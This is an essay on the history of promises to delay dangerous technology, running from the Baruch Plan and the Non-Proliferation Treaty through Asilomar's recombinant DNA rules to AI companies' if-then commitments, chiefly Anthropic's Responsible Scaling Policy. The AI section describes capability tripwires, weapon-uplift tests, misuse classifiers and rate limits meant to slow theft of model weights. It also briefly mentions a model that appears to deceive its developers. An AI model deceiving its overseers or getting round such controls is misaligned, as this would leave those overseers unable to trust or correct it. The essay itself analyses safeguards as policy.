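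Schelling's remedy for this kind of problem was to divide the exchange into small steps. The American plan did have stages, but the concessions at each stage were uneven. Control of raw materials came first, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory early. The United States would have released some theoretical knowledge early, but could have kept its bomb factory and stockpile until the end. The consultants thought the timing was a matter for negotiation and would not affect whether the system worked, though they recognised that it might decide whether anyone accepted the system.

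The condition for ending each stage was just as contentious. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints American terms from the press of the time, under which the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission would decide when each stage was complete. Most of the Commission's members usually sided with the United States, so this would not have reassured Moscow. In 1948 Gromyko also complained that the American plan had a detailed programme for controlling mines but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. His complaint had merit, since the most important of those plants were American. He said that the Soviet Union had proposed in 1947 to inspect all such plants as soon as a treaty took effect, and had then agreed to set up the control agency first and to inspect mines at the same time as the plants.

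The evidence about what the two governments wanted makes it doubtful that a better schedule could have saved the plan. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told an aide of Baruch's that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. In November the foreign minister, Molotov, suggested to Stalin that they add international control to the Soviet offer. The historian David Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Molotov suggested this because the Americans were attacking the offer for leaving it out. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, adds that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily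 think an agreement possible or even desirable.

Some American officials were not eager either. General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need another one or two decades to build a bomb, and Secretary of State Byrnes treated the American monopoly as leverage in talks with Moscow, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Someone who believed Groves had little reason to trade the monopoly away in 1946. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, records that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading scientific advisers, had expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. Their estimate was much closer, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

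By then the negotiations had long been over in practice, though not formally. The Soviet Union had abstained when the Commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, and both it and the United States had kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

### Reactors first

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The speech became known as Atoms for Peace. Unlike Baruch, Eisenhower did not ask anyone to accept full international control before the sharing began. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

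Congress changed the law in 1954 to permit nuclear exports, and the United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its statute required it to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that countries did not use its help for military purposes. The shared stockpile stayed small because supplier countries preferred to supply their customers directly. The agency owned none of the mines or plants that Acheson's consultants had wanted to put under international ownership, and its inspectors could go only where governments had agreed to admit them.

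India's case shows how aid given for peaceful use could also provide material for a bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspection. A reactor of this kind makes nearly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of operation. If CIRUS ran at full power for 70% of the year, it would produce about 10,000 megawatt-days, and so 9 to 10 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. By the mid-1960s India also had its own plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

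India's reasons to keep the promise weakened after it signed. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that if India used material from Canadian-supplied reactors in an explosive, Canada would have to reconsider its nuclear cooperation. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

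India's description of the test as peaceful was self-serving but not absurd by the standards of the time, since the United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas. Everybody could detect the test, but the promise of peaceful use was vague enough for India to argue that it had kept its word. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation, which hurt India's power programme, but it could not take back the plutonium or the training. India could also fuel the CIRUS reactor with its own uranium, so Canada had no easy way to shut it down.

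Barnard and colleagues had written 28 years earlier that if countries could run such reactors themselves, the only assurance against military use would be "the pledged word and the good faith of the nation itself."

### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 and in force from 1970, turned these loose arrangements into a general exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

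India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not forbid its 1974 test. But the test showed how little suppliers had agreed on conditions for their exports. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon afterwards and began to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the treaty does not prohibit. In practice, this was a move back towards the Acheson-Lilienthal report's distinction between safe and dangerous activities, although countries still owned the plants that carried out the dangerous ones.

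Safeguards made cheating at declared sites much easier to detect. Inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements, and they aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because converting it into weapon parts could take only weeks. These checks did not cover undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had been considered compliant, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it next to buildings that the IAEA regularly visited. The agency then obtained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agreed to an additional protocol.

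A member can also leave legally by giving three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew what was happening early enough to act, but no response they were willing to attempt would have stopped the test without unacceptable consequences.

The treaty also revived the old dispute over who should act first. Countries without nuclear weapons had to forgo them at once, while those with them promised to disarm, with no deadline and no outside body to judge whether they had complied. The countries without weapons had some leverage at first, because members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely and gave up much of that leverage. The treaty's five nuclear powers have dismantled many weapons since the Cold War, but all five still have nuclear arsenals.

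Even so, most countries have kept their side of the bargain. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 2026 there are nine. The treaty probably helped, but so did alliances, since West Germany and Japan had less need for bombs while the United States promised to defend them.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that civilian nuclear assistance contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. It trains engineers and supplies equipment that a weapons programme can also use, which makes such a programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. A government that later feels threatened will then be more tempted to start one. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that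 countries that had received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire bombs, especially if they faced security threats.

A government that already wants a bomb, or wants to keep the option open, has an extra reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so some of the correlation could exist because ambition led to assistance. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but nobody can measure what a government privately intended in, say, 1956.

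The type of help also matters. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he called sensitive assistance, meaning weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Barnard and colleagues would have predicted something similar, since they wanted to keep most of these activities out of national hands. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA itself were more likely to pursue weapons.

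Nicholas Miller disagreed more fundamentally in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that between 1954 and 2000 countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepted that such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argued that they also attract scrutiny and give foreign suppliers something to withhold. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It cancelled the purchase in January 1976, after the United States threatened to block financing for its next power reactor.

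The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements and Miller counted energy programmes. An agreement may provide only training or a research reactor, which a country keeps even if it later breaks its promise. A country with commercial power stations usually still needs foreign fuel, parts and loans, and could lose them if it breaks its promise. By 1960 Canada had already given India most of what it needed for a bomb, whereas the United States could still withhold something South Korea wanted.

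## Recombinant DNA: safe experiments first, dangerous ones later

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. They usually attached the gene to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copied the gene every time it divided. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in human intestines, so people worried that an altered strain might escape, spread and pass its new genes to bacteria that cause disease.

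Although nobody had been harmed and nobody knew whether anyone would be, the scientists postponed the most worrying experiments, then allowed most of them in stages over the next eight years. People often cite this as the best example of scientists successfully putting the safe parts of their field first. Their problem was easier than the one diplomats faced in 1946, because the promise came from a small group of researchers who mostly knew each other, and many of them depended on the same public agency for money.

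### From a letter to a set of rules

In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed his own experiment to insert genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. His committee published its answer, now known as the Berg letter, in July 1974.

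In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully before starting. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated and that the delay would sacrifice some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

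The halt was therefore narrow, and scientists knew roughly when they would reconsider it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it, although many had protested. Irving Johnson, a vice president of research at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* in 1983 that the company also halted its work until after the meeting.

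About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. The barriers would be strictest at the start, and scientists would adjust them as methods improved and they learned more about the risks. A few experiments would have to wait because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made potentially harmful products.

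The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. They applied immediately to NIH's own laboratories and to everyone working under its grants and contracts (NIH, 1976).

### Matching the barriers to a guess about the risk

The guidelines ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and assigned each rank two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept the organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive or spread if they got out. Each was supposed to work if the other failed.

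Physical containment had four levels. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added special equipment, including safety cabinets for some procedures. P3 required air to flow into the laboratory from outside so germs would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists did all their experiments through gloves fixed to the wall of an airtight cabinet.

The lowest biological level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human gut, with plasmids that could not transfer themselves to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or plasmids further, for example by making the bacteria dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to show in the laboratory that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign genes under natural conditions. EK3 required tests in animals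 as well. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reported that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval.

The table gives some of the levels Singer listed for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers inserted a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA without knowing what each fragment did.

| Source of the DNA | Minimum containment |
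|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The ranking was based on the idea that DNA from species more closely related to humans was more likely to contain viruses that could infect us, or genes that would work in our bodies. AI companies later adopted a similar scheme, in which models that reach certain capability thresholds need stronger safeguards.

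Researchers who found the rules burdensome had an alternative to breaking them, because they could move an experiment to a lower containment level by producing evidence that it was safe. If they purified a piece of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could reduce either the physical or the biological containment by one step. Once they had isolated and thoroughly tested a harmless gene, they could often work with it in an ordinary laboratory.

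Some experiments were forbidden at every level. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone the genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, or release altered organisms into the environment. They also could not give microbes new drug resistance if this might make a disease harder to treat. The 10-litre limit remained for bacteria that made harmful products, but NIH's committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

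The relaxation began with the host bacterium, K-12. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. After two rounds of public comment and a hearing, NIH issued new guidelines in December 1978 that lowered most containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. The new guidelines also let anyone propose a revision, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before its committee met to discuss it in public. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

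Judith Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that about 80% of all studies used K-12, and that by July 1981 the guidelines exempted research with it. But when some scientists proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, the committee voted 17 to 3 in 1982 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Under the original guidelines, containment was to change only when there was substantial relevant information. The evidence for the first big relaxation was mostly expert judgment and several years of laboratory work without an accident. NIH proposed its formal programme of risk experiments in April 1979, four months after relaxing the rules.

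### Insulin

People with diabetes used insulin from pig and cattle pancreases, which companies bought from slaughterhouses. The American supply of these glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975, while the number of Americans using insulin grew by 5 or 6% a year. Lilly worried about a shortage. Bacteria that carried the human insulin gene could prevent one, and three groups raced to make them: one at Harvard, one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and one at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, which worked with a new company called Genentech.

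The race produced the best-known violation of the guidelines. In early 1977 researchers at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria in March, after their laboratory chief discussed the matter with an NIH official. They repeated the work with another plasmid once NIH certified it in April, and in May they announced their success without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported in October that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments.

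The rules for human DNA were harder to satisfy. In 1978 a Harvard team went to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a high-containment laboratory, but returned without the human gene. The City of Hope and Genentech team built the gene from chemicals instead. This DNA had never been in a human cell, so it could not carry an unknown human virus, and the strictest rules did not apply. The rules may have helped this team win, but they were not its only advantage. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) points out that university researchers also had to train students and answer general scientific questions, while a company could concentrate on the product.

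*Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin*, by the Lilly scientists Chance and Frank, reports that bacteria first produced human insulin, about 20 billionths of a gram, on 24 August 1978, and that Lilly and Genentech signed a contract the next day. They then had to grow batch after batch of 10 litres or less to get a few milligrams.

In June 1979 Lilly asked NIH's committee for an exception, and in October it received permission to use 150-litre tanks. Lilly received permission for 2,000 litres in 1980, after committee members and NIH officials visited the plant. Healthy volunteers in London received the first injections that July, and a year later Lilly completed a 40,000-litre batch, four thousand times the original limit. It applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, in May 1982 and received approval on 28 October.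 Britain had approved the product two months earlier.

Lilly also took precautions in the design. It grew the two halves of the insulin molecule in separate bacteria and joined them afterwards. Junod (2007), the FDA's historian, explains that a bacterium that escaped and somehow settled in a person's gut would therefore not have produced working insulin. The bacteria also needed nutrients so specific that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

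Lilly asked for permission even though no federal law required it to. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money for this research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have covered companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A few states and cities did make the guidelines compulsory for everyone. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary procedure that let companies register their work while keeping trade secrets, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983.

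Companies probably had good commercial reasons to volunteer. Lilly needed the FDA's approval before it could sell any insulin, and the FDA had announced in 1978 that it intended to write its own rules for recombinant DNA. An accident at a company that had ignored NIH might also have revived the bills in Congress. Complying was a small burden by comparison, since NIH answered Lilly's first request in four months and patients could use animal insulin in the meantime.

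### Why the promise held

In 1974 few laboratories could do these experiments, and the people who ran the leading ones had signed the letter. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique. A scientist who ignored the halt would have offended the people who reviewed his papers and grant applications.

Scientists also gained little by cheating. At UCSF, obeying the certification rule would have delayed the work by about two months. University scientists mainly wanted credit for their discoveries, and to get it they had to publish what they had done. The guidelines also recommended that papers describe the containment used. This made violations fairly easy to notice, though the UCSF group showed that a laboratory could repeat the work within the rules and publish only the second version.

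NIH could take away a laboratory's money, and it eventually did so in a related case. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant DNA without his university's permission. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The experiment gave him no power to prevent the punishment, so a quick response, one of the five tests for a promise to delay, mattered less here than it would with a decisive military technology.

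The timing was also fortunate, because the promise became easier to keep just as breaking it became more profitable. The prospect of the largest profits emerged after August 1978, and NIH relaxed the rules that December. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and by mid-1981 most experiments were exempt from the rules. If the experts at Falmouth had found that K-12 could turn dangerous, Lilly and Genentech would have had to give up a valuable product for years, and nobody knows whether they would have kept following voluntary rules.

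A less flattering explanation is that NIH relaxed the rules because of money. Yi (2025), a historian of science, finds that by the late 1970s complaints about how regulation and patents affected scientific competition were increasingly overshadowing concern about biosafety. Commercial pressure may well have made NIH move faster. But laboratories around the world have since used these methods for decades, mostly under light rules, without the epidemics people feared, so NIH seems to have moved the rules in the right direction whatever its motives.

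### Criticisms

Most of the people at Asilomar were molecular biologists from universities and government. Irving Johnson complained that the organisers had invited too few infectious disease experts and too few people from industry who knew how to contain large volumes of microbes. He thought this made the rules too strict. The 10-litre limit, for instance, was about what a research laboratory could conveniently handle, and nobody had shown that a larger tank of a safe organism was more dangerous.

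Others objected that scientists were deciding what risks their neighbours should bear. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a board of residents reviewed it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none had known anything about recombinant DNA before. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Involving residents hardly changed the rules, though it probably made them easier for the city to accept. NIH's own committee grew from 14 members, all scientists, to 25 by the end of 1978, at least six of whom had to know about law, public health, ethics or similar subjects.

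A more serious criticism is that Asilomar neglected misuse. Its organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda to concentrate on accidents. Weakened bacteria protect well against accidents, but someone who wants to cause harm will choose a hardier strain. In June 1982 NIH's committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided against it because a 1972 international convention already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined that convention and was secretly breaking it. Its scientists were using genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer.

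Many scientists also came to think the risks had been exaggerated. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but later called Asilomar "an exercise in the theater of the absurd." He especially disliked that human DNA was placed in the highest risk category, which kept almost all basic researchers from working with it. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard.

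Watson was right about the harm to research on human genes, but in 1974 it was much harder to know that the risk was low. The first halt postponed a few types of experiment for seven months. That seems a reasonable delay for finding out whether a common gut bacterium could spread cancer genes, even though the answer was reassuring.

### Three later restraints in biology

The United States also used public funding to pause gain-of-function research, where safe experiments were harder to separate from dangerous ones. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more dangerous, for example to learn how bird flu might evolve to spread between people. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

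Scientists at Asilomar could weaken the host and still learn what they wanted about the gene. A gain-of-function experiment often has to produce the dangerous virus to answer its question, so its benefit is much harder to separate from its hazard. The US pause on funding these experiments did not cover privately funded or foreign laboratories. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of individual proposals, although no discovery had settled the argument about risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials wrote a new policy.

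Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, relied on a much looser promise. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it to create a baby would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV.

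When He Jiankui made the first gene-edited babies, editing tools were cheap and fertility clinics all over the world had the other necessary skills. He expected fame for being first. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not raise a public alarm. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but this could not undo the edits. In 2019, Paul Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for an explicit moratorium on making edited babies, backed by national governments. Most scientists still oppose the practice, and many countries forbid it, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

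The call not to build mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards making such a bacterium, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread without limit. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought that building one was at least a decade away.

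This promise is still voluntary, and nobody has announced making a mirror cell. It is easy to keep for now because nobody can make one yet. Much of the benefit also appears achievable without making anything alive. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which might be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The difficult case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could produce these molecules in quantity, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell, and scientists at meetings in 2025 disagreed about whether to restrict it.

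## Company pledges to pause, 2023 to 2026

AI companies began making formal promises about hazardous capabilities in 2023. Nobody knew when dangerous models would arrive, so the companies made the promises conditional. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay building or releasing it until safeguards Y are in place. Each AI company writes, interprets and amends its own rules, whereas NIH wrote the containment rules for laboratories that depended on its money.

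### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could replace a human expert in advising someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the model's ability to give such a person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that would do catastrophic damage.

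The safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and must make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to stop training when tests showed that the model was close to being able to give the advice.

The test is the hardest part of a pledge to write. Ideally, researchers would give novices some equipment and the model, and see whether they made a weapon more often than a group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and answer questions over a chat program, to learn where novices most need help. Most tests in 2024 were much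 simpler, and often just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these almost certainly cannot replace an expert, so they can show that a model is safe. But a model that does well may still be unable to replace an expert, so a high score does not show that it is dangerous.

Karnofsky hoped the format would appeal to people who disagreed about how soon the danger would come. People who expected it soon would get early safeguards, and the others would lose little more than the cost of testing.

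By mid-2024 three companies had published detailed policies, which differed in what the companies would delay. OpenAI said it would not release models that still posed "high" risk after safeguards, or further develop models that posed "critical" risk. Anthropic promised to pause both development and release as needed. Google DeepMind said it would pause work or add further protocols, and would decide case by case which safeguards a capability required.

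### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these documents and contained the clearest promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

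The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic had to put security for the weights in place before training such a model, and had to pass tests by expert attackers before releasing it. It also had to monitor its own employees' use of the model.

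Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so that a model that fell just short of the warning in one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

Under the policy, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, because a company that needs its next model to cover its current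 expenses will find it very hard to delay that model.

### The first time the trigger came near

In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it admitted in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. The company considered the risk minimal. The new version of its policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody knew how to measure one reliably.

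In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. On 14 May it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights. About a week later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from that month, described the company as weakening its promises. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, but amending a standard a week before having to meet it gives outsiders good grounds for suspicion.

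Level 3 brought real safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

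Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but applied them as a precaution. Because they were ready when the model was, the policy did not require a pause. Anthropic carried out the "then" part of its commitment, but this only mildly tested its promise to wait. It later wrote that the protections had come at a reasonable cost.

### Version 3.0

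On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected governments and other companies to be persuaded to act when a model reached a threshold, but the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was inconclusive, and it says that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

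Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the next level of safeguards looked out of reach for a company acting alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the next level loosely enough to meet it easily, but says this would have undermined the policy's intent.

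Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

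Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down by about as much. He thought a lone pause on ambiguous evidence would mostly look like a false alarm. He also worried that rigid rules make staff follow the letter of a safeguard instead of its purpose, and that the old policy was distorting the company's assessments of risk. That last worry is plausible, because people have a strong reason not to find danger if they know that finding it would stop the company for years.

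Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He points out that in 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and worked on the idea with him, suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. To use it, a company would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

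Karnofsky also says that Anthropic always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports this. It allowed the board to amend the policy and included the emergency clause, but expressly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. He does accept that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

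The strongest reply to Anthropic is that its reasons for the rewrite were foreseeable. A promise to pause matters mainly when competitors keep going, and in 2023 nobody had reason to think they would all stop. Much as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the rewrite may well have been the best choice from 2026 on, but employees may have joined Anthropic because of the old promise, and politicians may have seen less need for laws. Keeping the promise would also have cost far more by 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars, up from roughly 4 billion in 2023.

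Other critics worry that companies redefine danger as they get closer to it. Some suggest asking what a company would have promised in 2020, when a model that appeared to deceive its developers would probably have seemed a good reason to stop. Karnofsky objects to treating every loosening of a policy as dishonourable. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, and thinks people should judge each change on its merits. That is a fair way to judge a policy, but a rival or a government deciding whether to rely on a promise also needs to know whether the promise will still be in force next year.

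### What the policy still requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps some duties to delay but makes them depend on competitors. These duties apply only to models it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

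| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
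| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has such a model without strong safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The 2023 promise covered the last situation, which is the most likely one in a race, but the new promise does not. A single careless competitor now releases Anthropic from its commitment to pause, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

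The trigger also no longer includes Karnofsky's original example, a model that gives expert help with biological weapons. Such a model does not by itself create a duty to delay, although Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. The previous version of the policy, in force from May 2025, required Anthropic to restrict release and further scaling if it could not show that the safeguards for such a model were adequate.

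In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review the risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The new text has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to keep enough money for a pause.

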